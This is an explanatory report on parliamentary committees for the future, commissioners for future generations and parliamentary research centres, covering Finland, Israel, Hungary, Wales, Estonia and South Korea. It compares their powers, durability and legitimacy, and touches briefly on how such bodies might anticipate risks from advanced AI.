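# Parliamentary committees for the future and their role in anticipating AI risks

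## What committees for the future are and why parliaments set them up

A committee for the future is a parliamentary committee of elected members that examines long-term questions across all policy fields. Finland's parliament, the Eduskunta, created the first one in 1993, and a few other parliaments have since set up similar committees, several of them in Latin America. Most of these committees write reports rather than laws. Their members hear from researchers, consider several ways a development could unfold, and present their findings to the rest of parliament and the government.

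The Finnish committee's 17 members meet twice a week, according to the *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions* from EPTA, the network of technology assessment units in European parliaments. The committee formally has the same status as the other permanent committees, but it receives no draft laws. On its web page *Committee for the Future*, the Parliament of Finland ranks the members' own projects above the committee's other work. In 2025 the committee published a study of humanoid robots from the present to the 2040s. An ordinary committee would probably have taken up the subject only after a minister had drafted a bill about it.

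Parliaments have other ways to take the long term into account. Some places, such as Wales, have a commissioner for future generations, an appointed office-holder who represents the interests of people not yet born or too young to vote. Another option is a technology assessment office, an expert unit that advises legislators on the effects of new technologies. The US Congress launched the first in 1972 and closed it in the mid-1990s. The UK Parliament has had its own since 1989. *Future-focused research*, from the Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), the global organisation of national parliaments, describes the UK office. The main argument for a committee for the future is that politicians help study the issues themselves, whereas with a technology assessment office they read the results of experts' work.

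Committees for the future use strategic foresight, the structured study of several plausible futures in order to prepare for them. Forecasting, by contrast, tries to identify the most likely future. Foresight uses scenarios, which are consistent accounts of how things could go. *Institutional Innovations for Future Generations* (Averchenkova, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical set as one in which present trends continue, one of decline or collapse, and one of moderate or far-reaching improvement. A committee can then ask which of today's decisions would make sense in all of them, and which early signs would show that one of them was beginning to happen. Regularly looking for such signs is called horizon scanning. Anticipatory governance is the broader term for governing that uses foresight to act before a problem is fully visible. Acting early is particularly useful with new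 technologies because a technology is easier to steer while it is still taking shape.

### The problem they are meant to solve

Members of parliament know that laws often outlast the parliaments that pass them, but their job rewards short-term thinking. Terms are most commonly four or five years, and a member who faces an election in two years has little incentive to support a measure that costs voters money now and helps in twenty years. Averchenkova and colleagues cite a 2026 British study by Geese and Sullivan-Thomsett, which found that members of parliament were significantly less willing to argue for decarbonisation when it could lose them votes in their constituencies. Changes of government weaken the incentive further, since members have little reason to use their political influence on a plan that the next majority will scrap. The United States, for example, changed its status under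 the Paris climate agreement four times between 2016 and 2026.

Even members who want to look further ahead have little room to do so. Parliaments take hundreds of decisions a year, and governments supply most of the business. Motions from individual members seldom succeed, as Koskimaa and Raunio (2023) note in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, the first comparison of how committees for the future work. One ministry drafts each bill and one committee takes the lead on it, so a question that spans several ministries has no obvious committee to consider it. *A Senedd for Future Generations* (2026), by the Future Generations Commissioner for Wales, lists climate change, demographic shifts, technological disruption and inequality between generations among the subjects that do not always fit the committees of the Welsh parliament. The commissioner recommends a committee for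 the future, even though some countries would consider an office like his as an alternative to one.

Children and people not yet born also bear the consequences but have no vote. Children will get one eventually. People not yet born cannot tell anyone what they want, and they will presumably disagree among themselves as much as people do now. Some philosophers question the very idea of justice between generations, arguing that present and future interests cannot be reconciled, or that each generation should deal with the challenges it meets. Averchenkova and colleagues reply that these interests can converge, and that we can safely assume future people will need clean air, food and water, and probably security and self-determination. That reply works well for climate policy but is less helpful in deciding how far a society should hand decisions to machines, because people with all their basic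 needs met could still want opposite things.

A committee for the future can choose its own subjects despite the government's control of the agenda, and its broad remit lets it work across the division by ministry. It does not remove electoral pressure, because its members still want to keep their seats. Koskimaa and Raunio concede that short electoral cycles will remain the main cause of political short-sightedness, whatever new bodies a parliament creates.

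Many parliamentarians have thought a committee for the future unnecessary or even harmful. When Finnish members first proposed theirs, leading officials and politicians in the Eduskunta objected that existing committees could do foresight too. The German Bundestag twice considered and rejected a full committee on the future because its established committees feared a "supercommittee" that could override them. The Finnish objection has some force. Koskimaa and Raunio themselves suggest that a parliament could require an assessment of long-term effects with every government bill, or that each ordinary committee could set aside part of its year for scenarios. Either option would avoid a dispute over committees' powers, but would leave no single committee responsible for a question that falls under four ministries.

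In most countries, governments already do most of the foresight, with more staff and better data than parliaments have. One reason to involve parliaments as well is that it gives more politicians a stake in the results. Only a small fraction of elected politicians ever sit in the cabinet, and a plan that runs across several terms needs the support of people who will hold power later, some of whom are now in opposition. Members who have done foresight themselves are also better placed to check the government's version of it. *Political Institutions and Long-Term Policymaking* (Koskimaa and Raunio, 2024) reports a general expectation that involving legislators will make national foresight more legitimate. That expectation is reasonable, but Koskimaa and Raunio's 2023 article listed as an open question whether parliamentary involvement makes a difference, compared with countries that leave foresight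 to the executive.

### How foresight work differs from ordinary committee work

An ordinary committee receives a bill from the government, examines it in detail and hears evidence from interest groups, and then the plenary votes. Koskimaa and Raunio contrast this with an ideal type of foresight work, which they based mainly on the Finnish committee.

| | Ordinary committee work | Foresight work |
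|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Government bills, budgets, topical debates | Mostly projects that the members choose; also government reports on the future |
| Time span | Current problems and annual budgets | Several decades, sometimes longer |
| Subject | Usually one policy field and one ministry | Questions that cross several fields |
| Party discipline | Strong; members support or oppose the government | Weak or absent |
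| Evidence | Mostly from business, trade unions and large associations | From researchers, think tanks, officials and the wider public |
| Output | A position on a bill, then a vote | A long report with scenarios, often written with outside experts |

These features depend on each other. When no bill is at stake, a government loses nothing if its own members disagree with it in committee, so party leaders can leave them alone. Without a government timetable, members can spend months on one subject and call whichever witnesses they like. If the committee worked more closely on current bills, party discipline would presumably return.

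This detachment can limit the committees' influence. In a lecture that the Austrian Parliament published in *Seminar "Time(s) and Parliaments"* (2025), Tapio Raunio said that future committees are often sidelined and that many members think them too obscure to matter. He disagrees with those members.

Real committees also don't fit the table neatly. In Paraguay, the Senate's advisory committee on science, technology, innovation and the future received 28 bills and government policies during its 2023–2024 session and gave opinions on nine, according to the IPU's *Proactive parliaments* (2025). This is fairly ordinary committee work. Lithuania's committee passed a resolution on energy independence in 2022 with specific measures for three ministries, and the energy ministry responded with a plan for public buildings. The ideal type also rests on thin evidence outside Finland. Koskimaa and Raunio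 read official documents and interviewed ten officials and members of parliament across ten countries. The right-hand column is best read as a description of the Finnish committee, which other parliaments have copied to varying degrees.

### How many exist

Published counts run from one to 43, and nearly all of the spread comes from what people chose to count.

Hanretty and Koskimaa (2025) give the strictest count in *A More Future-Oriented Legislature*, calling Finland's the only "genuinely institutionalized" future committee in the world. Their standard excludes any body that a new majority could quietly drop after the next election, so it is useful for judging durability but a poor guide to what other parliaments are doing.

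Koskimaa and Raunio counted ten parliamentary bodies for the future in 2023. To be included, a body had to have a specific remit to assess long-term challenges for society and directly involve members of parliament. They left out technology assessment offices, research services, regional parliaments and committees that deal only with sustainable development. Eight of the ten are committees, in Finland, Chile, Brazil, Austria, Iceland, the Philippines, Lithuania and Uruguay. The other two are research centres attached to the parliaments of Estonia and South Korea, which they acknowledge are borderline cases. Only 16% of the world's national legislatures answered their survey, so they also checked every parliament's website.

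The Finnish committee had needed its own list the year before, when it was deciding whom to invite to the first world summit. The foreign ministry surveyed some 80 countries through its embassies. The foreword to the Parliament of Finland's *The World Summit of the Committees of the Future 2022* (2022) reports that the survey found some kind of futures work in 43 parliaments. That is the largest number in circulation, but it covers any futures work, and in many of the 43 ordinary committees shared that work. The organisers wanted permanent bodies of elected members with a broad mandate. They found six that were plainly committees of the future and eight more that came close under another name, such as Canada's committee on industry and technology. Paraguay founded a committee in time to receive a fifteenth invitation. Two lists that both include a country may still be counting different bodies.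 Austria's committee at the summit was one on research, innovation and digitalisation, while Koskimaa and Raunio had counted a different committee, in the upper house.

*Committees of the Future* (2024), an IPU concept note for a panel discussion, gives the often-repeated figure of "as many as 30 parliaments" with committees similar to Finland's. The note doesn't list the parliaments or give a criterion for counting them, so nobody can check the figure against the other counts. It may well include near-equivalents like those the Finnish organisers invited. These would fit the definition that the IPU borrows elsewhere from the United Nations Development Programme, which covers any parliamentary body responsible for "anticipating and prospecting the future".

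More recent counts have stayed low. In June 2025, Raunio spoke of about ten parliaments. A month later, *Parliamentary Committees for the Future* (Aceituno 2025), a blog post for the United Nations University, put the number at 14 or more, although its table marks only 13 as active. Two of the 13 would fail Koskimaa and Raunio's test, because Scotland's Futures Forum belongs to a regional parliament and the British all-party group on future generations is an informal club of interested members. The other eleven are the 2023 list plus Paraguay. Eleven is therefore a fair working figure for dedicated national bodies in mid-2025, and a count of 30 would need evidence of nineteen more.

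The idea has spread slowly, to eleven parliaments in 32 years, even though international organisations have praised it warmly. In *Expanding anticipatory governance to legislatures*, an earlier study of how the model spread, Koskimaa and Raunio (2022) emphasise the Finnish example, loose networks of like-minded people and, above all, individual members of parliament who wanted such a body. Parliaments where no member pushes for a committee leave foresight to the government.

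### Where AI comes in

Advanced AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day and their expected successors. Because the same system can write software, draft a legal brief and tutor a child, no single ministry is responsible for it. The risks fall roughly into three kinds. People can misuse a system, for instance to break into computer networks or deceive voters on a large scale. Developers and users can lose control of a system, meaning that it acts in ways they did not intend and they fail to notice, correct or stop it in time. And a system that does what its users ask can still harm institutions and employment, if it displaces employees faster than they can find other jobs or leaves citizens unable to tell which information to trust.

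In theory, AI suits a committee for the future very well because it affects every field, the evidence about it is uncertain, and the rules are still open to influence. It also crosses borders. Poland's committee on digitalisation pointed out in the Parliament of Finland's summit publication that developers build the most important models on data from many countries and then apply them everywhere at once, whatever the local law.

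A parliament can act on AI without a committee for the future. By early 2026, more than 60 parliaments had taken significant action on AI through legislation, specialised committees, inquiries or public consultations. Even on the IPU's generous count of committees for the future, most of those parliaments must have acted without one. To be useful, a new committee therefore has to add something those parliaments lack.

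The time span is also a difficulty. In 2022 the Finnish organisers left out committees that worked only on the UN's sustainable development goals, partly because the goals' 2030 deadline was too close for proper futures thinking. Yet some of the most important decisions about advanced AI may come before then. A committee that keeps to the loose timetables and long reports that suited studies of the 2040s could reach a good answer after the government has acted, or after it no longer can.

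## Choosing between a committee, a commissioner and a research centre

A parliament that wants a standing body for the future can give the work to a committee of its own members, appoint a commissioner from outside politics, or hire researchers for a research centre. The choice affects how far the body can interfere with the government's plans and how likely it is to outlast its founders.

A committee is probably the cheapest option. Finland's has four permanent civil servants and about €70,000 a year for research, according to *Democratic Governance for the Future* (Rose and Hoffmann, 2026), a collection of case studies for the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung. Parties nominate the members of such a committee, as they do for any other, and the members answer to parliament and eventually to voters. The committee can advise and publish, but it cannot delay a law.

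A committee can also disappear quickly. Argentina's Senate created an advisory Future Commission in mid-2019, and its first task was to study how work in the country would change over the next 10 to 20 years. Some of the planned working groups met, but the government changed in December and the commission ended without issuing its report. Koskimaa and Raunio, who describe the episode in *Curtailing political short-termism in legislatures*, conclude that the commission lacked broad support among senators. Some surviving committees have no permanent status. Iceland's, for example, runs only until the end of the electoral term.

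### Commissioners who could delay decisions: Israel and Hungary

The Knesset, Israel's parliament, created its Commission for Future Generations in March 2001. Yosef Lapid, who led the small liberal party Shinui, proposed the bill. Despite its name, the commission consisted of one commissioner with up to four staff and a budget of 2 million shekels (about €400,000) a year. The commissioner was Shlomo Shoham, a former judge who had been legal adviser to the Knesset's law committee.

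The law was meant to keep party politics out of the appointment. Three members of the Knesset and three academics drew up a shortlist of people who had stayed out of politics for at least two years, and the Speaker appointed one of them for five years. The Speaker could dismiss the commissioner only for misconduct, incapacity or a criminal conviction, and only with the agreement of another committee.

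A paper by the Knesset Commission for Future Generations (2016), written while the office existed but posted online years later, includes a translation of the law. The Knesset had to send the commissioner every bill. If he declared that a bill mattered to future generations, the chair of the responsible committee had to invite him to the debate, and a summary of his opinion went to the plenary with the bill. He could demand documents from ministries and state enterprises. His remit included science, technology, the environment, health and education, but not foreign or security policy.

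The commissioner's power to delay bills, which the law never mentions, came from a scheduling clause that required committee chairs to allow "reasonable time" for him to collect data and write his evaluation. The translation does not make clear who decided what was reasonable, but Rose and Hoffmann describe the decision as the commissioner's. He could therefore hold up a bill by asking for more time, which was most useful against budget laws with a fixed deadline. Committees could avoid delays by agreeing changes with him in advance.

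Shoham used this power cautiously, because a simple majority could amend the law that had created his office. He informally threatened to use it at least once, to speed up a law that brought disabled children into ordinary schools.

Despite his caution, the Knesset appointed no successor when his term ended in 2006, contrary to its own law, and it abolished the commission in 2010. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development (FDSD) cites a review by the researcher Naama Teschner, who attributed the abolition to the cost and to members' feeling that the commission had too much authority to interfere in their work. One member complained that it had gone beyond providing facts to "determining morally what is good and what is bad". Interference is the more convincing explanation, since an office of five people was a small part of the national budget. The commission also lost its main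 sponsor when Lapid retired from politics in 2006, just as it needed a new commissioner.

Hungary's office had a much broader campaign behind it. The non-governmental organisation Protect the Future had pressed for one since the 1990s, and two attempts in parliament had failed. On the third attempt, the parties reached a deal at a round table and the campaigners immediately held a press conference, after which backing out would have been too damaging for any party. According to an account in IGJR, a journal on justice between generations, the text kept 85% of the powers the campaigners had proposed. Parliament passed the law almost unanimously in late 2007. Three rounds of voting on a commissioner then failed before members agreed on the lawyer Sándor Fülöp in May 2008.

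To get the votes, supporters had to narrow the mandate from justice between generations to the environment. Fülöp interpreted it broadly, but a commissioner with the same mandate today could probably say little about advanced AI beyond the electricity and water that data centres use.

Within this narrower field, Fülöp had more power than Shoham. He could propose legislation, speak in the plenary, ask the Constitutional Court to review a law and investigate complaints from the public. Authorities had 30 days to reply to his recommendations. He could suspend administrative decisions that threatened irreversible environmental damage, but he could not delay bills. He had 35 staff and a budget of just under €1 million a year. The president nominated him, and electing or dismissing him required the votes of two-thirds of parliament.

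The journal Solutions credits the office with stopping, among other things, a military radar beside a residential area of Pécs, the privatisation of public water utilities and a shopping mall on a protected peat bog. The list is sympathetic to Fülöp and may overstate what the office achieved, but work of this kind gave many officials and investors reason to resent him. Members of parliament disagreed over the economic effects of his work, and he clashed with a wealthy supporter of Viktor Orbán's government.

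Orbán's coalition had won two-thirds of the seats in 2010, so the two-thirds requirement for dismissing Fülöp no longer protected him. Under the new constitution, his office became part of the office of the Commissioner for Fundamental Rights in January 2012. The deputy for future generations kept most of the formal powers but can use them only with the commissioner's agreement. The research project Converge reported that the staff had shrunk to four. Fülöp resigned later that year. Some accounts say that Hungary's office survives, because parliament still elects the deputy, while others say that it closed.

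### Wales: a commissioner who can only recommend

The Welsh commissioner deals mainly with public administration. The Well-being of Future Generations (Wales) Act 2015 currently requires 56 public bodies, including government departments, to set objectives for improving well-being and take all reasonable steps to meet them. The Act also prescribes five ways of working, among them preventing problems and balancing short-term needs against long-term ones.

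The commissioner has a legal duty to act as a guardian of future generations' ability to meet their needs, and does this by advising public bodies, checking their progress and making recommendations. The commissioner can ask a body for internal information but cannot suspend its decisions or delay a bill. A body must follow a recommendation unless it has a good reason not to or chooses another way of reaching the goal. This power is modest, but officials cannot simply ignore the commissioner, because the body must explain any refusal in a reply that the public can read.

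The Welsh Government appoints the commissioner for seven years and must approve the number of staff and their pay. The office has 27 staff and a budget of about £1.6 million a year, plus some project money. In nominal terms, that budget is well above what either Israel or Hungary spent, which is another reason to doubt that cost alone ended the Israeli commission.

Sophie Howe took office in February 2016 and served a full term, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023. The office's budget and staff have fallen slightly. Debisso and Szabó (2021) consider the Welsh office much closer to the Hungarian model than Norway's ombudsperson for children is. The Welsh and Hungarian models are similar in purpose, but Walker lacks the power Fülöp had in Hungary to stop things. The Welsh office has survived, but for its first ten years it worked only under governments led by Labour, the party that had created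 it.

### Research centres and the closure of the US office

Estonia and South Korea have given the work to researchers employed by parliament. Estonia's government wanted to host a foresight institute itself, but a few members of the Riigikogu, the country's parliament, gathered enough support to put it there instead. The Foresight Centre began work in 2017 under its own law. Parliament, the president and the academic community choose a council of five experts, which approves the centre's plan and reviews its use of the budget, according to the IPU.

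The centre runs three to five projects a year, each with a steering group of officials, academics and MPs. About a third of MPs take part in these groups, but only around 10% take an active interest in the centre's work, which suggests that many join because a topic concerns them and then move on.

In South Korea, two successive speakers of the National Assembly wanted a committee for the future. Members and the finance ministry opposed it, and the Assembly set up a research institute as a compromise. The National Assembly Futures Institute opened in 2018 with a legal guarantee of independence and political neutrality. Each party recommends experts for its board. But according to Koskimaa and Raunio, the Speaker has considerable influence because the Speaker appoints the institute's president and approves its budget and work plan.

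The institute asks the Assembly's committees for research topics every year, but it has no formal right to submit statements to them. Its contact with the committee that receives its reports seemed irregular when Koskimaa and Raunio studied it. Both research centres were still operating in mid-2025. They are unlikely to provoke the kind of anger that Shoham did. The greater danger is that members will stop reading the centres' work and then question its funding.

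The US Office of Technology Assessment shows that neither expertise nor long service protects a body from closure. It had advised Congress for more than two decades, and European parliaments had copied the idea in the 1980s. Although the office had no power to delay a bill, a new majority closed it to save money and because they considered its work politicised.

An expert unit needs every large party to believe it is neutral, including parties that had no part in founding it. South Korea's arrangement is sensible in this respect, since each party helps choose the board. It may not do much to protect the unit from a majority that simply wants to cut spending.

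### Whether influence shortens a body's life

Koskimaa and Raunio argue that a committee for the future cannot have direct influence over laws and also last. They extend the argument to commissioners. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Only members of parliament can create a body inside parliament and keep it going.
2. Parties, ordinary committees and the government already divide the power over laws among themselves and want to keep their shares.
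3. A body for the future that can change or delay laws takes some of that power away.
4. The people who lose power will weaken or close the body unless it has enough support to resist them.
5. A body without such power threatens nobody, so it can survive if members find it useful and it has allies in the country's foresight network, meaning the ministries, research institutes, companies and associations that do or use foresight.

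The first premise is true, but the number of members needed to close a body also matters. The Knesset could end its commission by failing to fill a vacancy. Hungary's parliament needed a two-thirds majority to remove its commissioner, which would have been good protection against most governments. The second premise also seems right, and the German Bundestag's fear of a "supercommittee" is a good example.

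Wales, which Koskimaa and Raunio's comparison did not cover, casts some doubt on the third premise. The Welsh commissioner has some real power, but mostly over administrators, who cannot vote on repealing the Act. Members of the Welsh parliament lose nothing when a public body has to explain why it rejected a recommendation. This suggests that founders should consider whom a power constrains as well as how strong it is.

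A defender of the thesis could reply, with some support, that Wales has kept its commissioner because the office changes so little. Rose and Hoffmann quote the Auditor General for Wales, who found that the Act influences planning and daily decisions but "is not driving the system-wide change that was intended". The Welsh commissioner is probably a middle case, with limited influence and a position that has been fairly secure so far.

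Israel fits the fourth premise well. Hungary is less clear, because the reform that made Fülöp a deputy did the same to other independent ombudsmen, according to *The Role of the Ombudsman*, a page by the Hungarian commissioner's office (AJBH). Orbán's majority might have merged the offices even if Fülöp had never stopped a building project.

The phrase "enough support" is also unclear. Koskimaa and Raunio say that Israel's commission never had broad cross-party support, but Rose and Hoffmann say that it had broad support in the Knesset when it began. The vote to create Hungary's office was almost unanimous. If we decide that support was insufficient only after an office closes, the premise can explain any outcome. To be useful, the premise would need a measure of support taken beforehand, such as how many parties would commit to the office in their manifestos.

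The evidence fits the fifth premise least well. Argentina's commission and the US office had little or no power over laws, and both closed. Koskimaa and Raunio say that weakness alone is not enough, and they blame Argentina's failure on poor links with the government and the Senate. But if a lack of support explains the failures of both weak and strong bodies, it is harder to tell how much strength matters.

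Rose (2024), in *Can we represent future generations in myopic democracies?*, scored eight independent offices and councils that represent future generations, four of which had closed. Each got one point for every formal feature that could help it influence decisions, up to 21. Hungary's original ombudsman scored 19, Israel's commissioner 15 and the Welsh commissioner 12. France's Council for the Rights of Future Generations, which lasted only from 1993 to 1995, scored lowest, with 6. Its president resigned in protest at nuclear weapons tests, and nobody filled the positions again.

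In Rose's study, the two strongest bodies and the weakest had all closed. Rose concludes that the safest design is a body of medium strength, based on an ordinary act of parliament, where politicians and the office depend on each other to some extent. Both bodies that rested only on secondary rules closed.

This evidence is useful, but the medium-strength result is fragile. One of Rose's four survivors is Hungary's deputy commissioner, which exists only because parliament downgraded the original office. Another is Malta's Guardian of Future Generations, a five-person commission with a €70,000 budget. All its members resigned in 2015 because they lacked the resources to do the job, and it had no regular membership again until December 2016. The scoring also weights every feature equally, so a right to advise adds as much to the score as a power to suspend a decision.

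The closures better fit a simpler pattern, in which bodies close around the time political control changes. All four closures that Rose studied happened close to a change of government, as did that of Argentina's commission, and the US office closed after the majority in Congress changed. Most of the committees that Koskimaa and Raunio studied have survived at least one change of government, so such a change does not usually end these bodies. But the risk is higher around one, and founders would do well to ask whether the current opposition would keep the body if it won.

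Koskimaa and Raunio compared ten surviving bodies with three that had closed, a sample too small to settle much. The only two bodies with strong powers were also the only two commissioners, so nobody can separate the effect of strong powers from the effect of giving them to one person. Koskimaa and Raunio think a single person is bound to divide opinion in a parliament. A committee with power to delay bills might do better or worse, but the sample doesn't include one. Most of the surviving committees are also young. Apart from Finland's, the oldest dates from 2012.

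The evidence indicates that giving one appointed person the power to obstruct elected politicians puts the office at risk. It does not support the full thesis, because it does not show that a weak body is safe.

Israel and Hungary both created strong bodies to restrain short-sighted politicians, and did so in difficult economic conditions. Some philosophers doubt that a parliament would ever get to choose between such bodies, because they think short-sighted politicians would not create one to restrain themselves. Rose rightly treats the two countries as counterexamples, although he adds that nobody knows how many similar proposals failed.

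A short-lived office can also be useful. Shoham's commission worked for five years and helped to change several laws. Where decisions are urgent, as they may be with advanced AI, a parliament could reasonably prefer a strong office that might close after one term to a weak one that lasts much longer. Durability matters more for subjects such as pensions or demographic change, where the same questions come up in every parliament.

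### Whether an unelected person may speak for people not yet born

The Knesset member who objected to moral judgements from an outsider had a serious point. Voters can remove a member of parliament who gets things wrong, but a commissioner claims to speak for future generations, who have no way of disagreeing.

The political scientist Graham Smith sets out three challenges in *Enhancing the legitimacy of offices for future generations* (2019). An unelected agency may constrain a government and its laws. A single office may be unable to represent the many different interests of future people. Such offices are also politically fragile. The first two challenges are about whether anyone should have this power at all. The third is practical, and it gets worse if the first two have no good answer.

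One defence of unelected commissioners is that democracies already rely on independent bodies, such as courts and auditors, to check elected politicians. Smith (2015), in *The Democratic Case for an Office for Future Generations*, calls independent oversight a critical democratic function. The comparison with auditors fits the Welsh commissioner, who checks public bodies against goals in an Act, much as an auditor checks spending against rules that parliament has approved. It fits Shoham, the Israeli commissioner, less well because he had to work out for himself what the interests of future generations were.

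His answer was to try to leave future people the widest possible range of choices, and he saw it as his job to oppose decisions that would severely restrict them. In *Representing future generations*, the political theorist Dennis Thompson defends the related idea that people alive today can act as trustees of the democratic process on behalf of those who come later. On this view, a commissioner needs to make sure that people in 2100 can still choose between more roads and more forests, but doesn't need to know which they will want.

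Keeping options open is a good answer to the problem of differing interests, though it leaves plenty to argue about. It costs money now, and no society can afford to keep every option open, so somebody still has to decide which ones matter.

Another answer to the objection is to change the office's powers. Tremmel (2021), in *Four Branches Model of Government*, proposes that offices for future generations should have the right to initiate legislation but not to delay or prevent it. Elected members would then make every decision, including whether to ignore the office. This would remove most of the democratic objection, but also the threat that Shoham used to help disabled children into ordinary schools. A delay leaves the final vote with parliament too, at least formally, but close to a budget deadline it can defeat a bill.

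Smith's own solution is to involve the public systematically in the office's work, for instance through panels of citizens who hear evidence and deliberate. This would bring in a wider range of views than one commissioner has and could make the office harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. But the citizens on a panel cannot consent on behalf of people who are not yet born. Public support also did not save the offices in Israel and Hungary.

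Setälä (2024) argues in *The Politics of Non‐Existence* that future generations are likely to remain inadequately represented. That seems right, and it applies to committees too. Elected members have the authority to make laws, but that authority comes from present voters, whose preference for quick benefits is part of the problem. Members also have no better claim than a commissioner to know what future people will want.

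The legitimacy objection is therefore much stronger against a power to obstruct elected politicians than against a power to speak. Anyone may argue in public for people not yet born, and a parliament may pay someone to do it well. Requiring officials to reply, as Wales does, is also easy to defend. To justify a power to obstruct, a parliament should at least write into the law which interests the office protects and how long a delay can last.

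### Comparing the forms

A parliament can combine these forms. In *Souvenirs from Oxford, part 3*, published by the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, a former member of the Finnish parliament proposed adding an independent ombudsman for the future, with power to initiate legislation, to the country's existing committee. The ombudsman would be a full-time advocate, working alongside committee members who can take the arguments back to their parties. If a new majority closed either body, the other could still defend the future in parliament.

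| Form | Powers | Independence | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee of members (Finland, Argentina) | Chooses subjects, publishes reports and advises; cannot delay laws | Members belong to parties and face re-election | Finland's has lasted since 1993; Argentina's ended within months |
| Commissioner with power to delay (Israel, Hungary) | Comments on bills, proposes laws and demands information; could delay bills in Israel and suspend administrative decisions in Hungary | High: no party role, and strong protection from dismissal | Five years of work in Israel; under four as a separate office in Hungary |
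| Commissioner who recommends (Wales) | Advises and monitors public bodies, which must explain a refusal | Chooses own staff, but the government makes the appointment and influences the budget | In place since 2016 and now in a second term |
| Parliamentary research centre (Estonia, South Korea) | Produces studies and scenarios; has no power over bills | Legal guarantees and expert boards; the Speaker has considerable influence in South Korea | Estonia's has operated since 2017 and South Korea's since 2018 |
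| Technology assessment office (United States) | Advised Congress on technology; had no power over bills | Relied on Congress for money and on a reputation for neutrality | Lasted from 1972 to the mid-1990s |

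## Setting the mandate, the membership and the working methods

A parliament that chooses to set up a committee of its own members must then decide what the committee will work on, who will sit on it and who must respond to its findings. Finland's committee is the best example to start with because researchers have described its procedures in detail. Its founders made several concessions to establish it, and these still shape how it works.

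### How Finland got its committee

The idea grew out of Tutkas, an association of researchers and members of parliament that discussed a foresight body in the 1980s. Two members of parliament, both academics from the Helsinki University of Technology, took it up. Martti Tiuri, a conservative, was a professor of radio technology. Eero Paloheimo, a Green, won his seat in 1987 and told reporters that politics was too short-sighted and that he wanted to do something about it. When Tutkas asked to hold an annual discussion of the future in the plenary chamber, the Speaker refused.

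Paloheimo spent five years lobbying nearly every other member in person. By 1992, 167 of the 200 had signed his motion, a record for a motion by an individual member. As Arter (2000) notes in *The Model for Parliaments in the Future?*, this exceeded the five-sixths majority needed to amend the constitution within a single parliament. The motion called for government reports rather than a committee. Every new government would have had to present its long-term plans alongside its programme, in a type of report that cannot lead to a vote of confidence.

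Parliament's Constitutional Committee rejected the motion in September 1992. It argued that a term with several governments would produce several reports, that ministers fresh from coalition talks were unlikely to write a good one, and that it would be exceptional to require a government to report on plans beyond its own term. Leading officials and politicians added that a body working across all fields would contribute nothing to law-making and could disrupt other committees' work. Tiuri then proposed a compromise that left the constitution unchanged and asked the government to consider binding rules for one report per term. The compromise passed by 96 votes to 54.

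The drop from 167 signatures to 96 votes within a few months suggests that founders should be wary of counting signatures as support, although the motion and the compromise were different texts and many members did not vote.

When the Finnish government submitted its first report in autumn 1993, the country was in its worst-ever recession and had applied to join the European Union. Parliament wanted a separate body to answer the report, and on 28 October it referred the report to a temporary committee. Five of the committee's members met daily during Easter week 1994 to write three scenarios: one in which the world brought its problems under control, one in which they escalated, and one in between. The committee settled about 90% of the points in its reply without a vote. It decided one point, on development aid and family planning, by tossing a coin.

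After the 1995 election, parliament took nearly a year to set the committee up again. The Speaker's support was important in overcoming civil servants' reluctance. Paloheimo had left parliament by then, and Tiuri became chair. The committee also gained a second task, assessing the effects of new technologies, which gave it work when there was no government report to answer. But without permanent status it struggled to arrange meetings, and members came and went during them.

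In December 1999 the Constitutional Committee voted 13 to 4 against making the committee permanent. Supporters replied that nobody would take a temporary committee seriously, and that the committees for foreign and European affairs did not really prepare laws either. One newly elected member told the plenary that an experienced colleague had advised him against joining "a bit of a hoo-ha committee". He had still wanted a seat on it, but he voted against making it permanent. The plenary approved permanent status by 96 votes to 73 in a free vote, and the change took effect in 2000.

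### What the committee does during a term

The formal cycle starts with the Government Report on the Future. The prime minister chooses the theme and the Prime Minister's Office directs the drafting. Koskimaa and Raunio (2020), in *Encouraging a longer time horizon*, list themes such as population ageing in 2004, a carbon-neutral future in 2009 and the future of work in 2017. The committee talks to the Prime Minister's Office throughout and sometimes influences the choice of theme. In 1999 it wrote to the prime minister asking for a report on the information society, but the next report, in 2001, dealt with population and work.

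The government now submits the report in two parts. The first presents broad scenarios, and the second covers one theme the government considers especially important. All the ministries prepared the latest first part together, according to the Finnish Government's *Government Report on the Future*. It describes four possible worlds in 2045, dominated by cooperation, technology giants, rival blocs or breakdown. Parliament had asked for this joint preparation in an earlier reply. That is a modest success for the committee, though it concerns how the government studies the future rather than how it acts on what it learns.

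The committee then holds hearings. For the latest report it heard 58 experts, who are named in its report to the plenary, *Valiokunnan mietintö TuVM 1/2026 vp* (Tulevaisuusvaliokunta, 2026). In autumn 2025 the experts assessed the quality of the scenarios. Members then chose seven themes for a second round in spring 2026, including the Arctic, the changing world order, and the threats and opportunities of AI.

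About a third of the 58 came from universities. Across all Finnish committees, academics made up about 9% of the experts heard in 2014, according to Raunio's *Committees in the Finnish Eduskunta*. Calling more researchers makes the committee less dependent on organisations with a stake in current policy. But the committee may also hear less about which groups will resist a change, something an ordinary committee learns early.

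The experts considered the scenarios systematic but too general. They wanted estimates of how likely each development was, because it is hard to set priorities without them. The committee agreed, according to a speaker in the plenary debate recorded in the Eduskunta's *Punkt i protokollet PR 56/2026 rd* (2026). Parliament had also sent the government's report to its 16 other permanent committees and invited statements. Seven responded, but the committees for finance, foreign affairs and commerce did not.

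The committee then drafts parliament's reply, which the plenary debates and adopts. The most important parts are the resolutions, in which parliament tells the government what it wants done. The government has to explain in its annual reports how it has responded. A resolution stays in force, even after an election, until the committee removes it. Few other tools let one parliament keep a long-term question in front of the next government.

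A 2007 review by the Prime Minister's Office found that resolutions worded in general terms spread responsibility over several ministries and were hard to carry out and monitor. The eight demands in the Eduskunta's reply of 27 May 2026, *Eduskunnan kirjelmä EK 25/2026 vp* (2026), vary widely in precision. It will be easy to check whether a future government meets the first, which would reverse the order of the two reports. Ministries would finish the scenarios about a year before an election, so that everyone could start from the same evidence. The parties could then choose the special theme during coalition talks, and the government would report on it at the start of the term, while it still had time to act.

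The third demand is that the government prepare better for the changes AI will bring, and for uncertainty and continual crises in general. It does not specify a ministry, deadline or measure, so a minister could claim to have met it with almost any programme.

The proposed new order also responds to an old timing problem. The committee has usually submitted its reply at the end of the term, when other business leaves the plenary little time for a long document.

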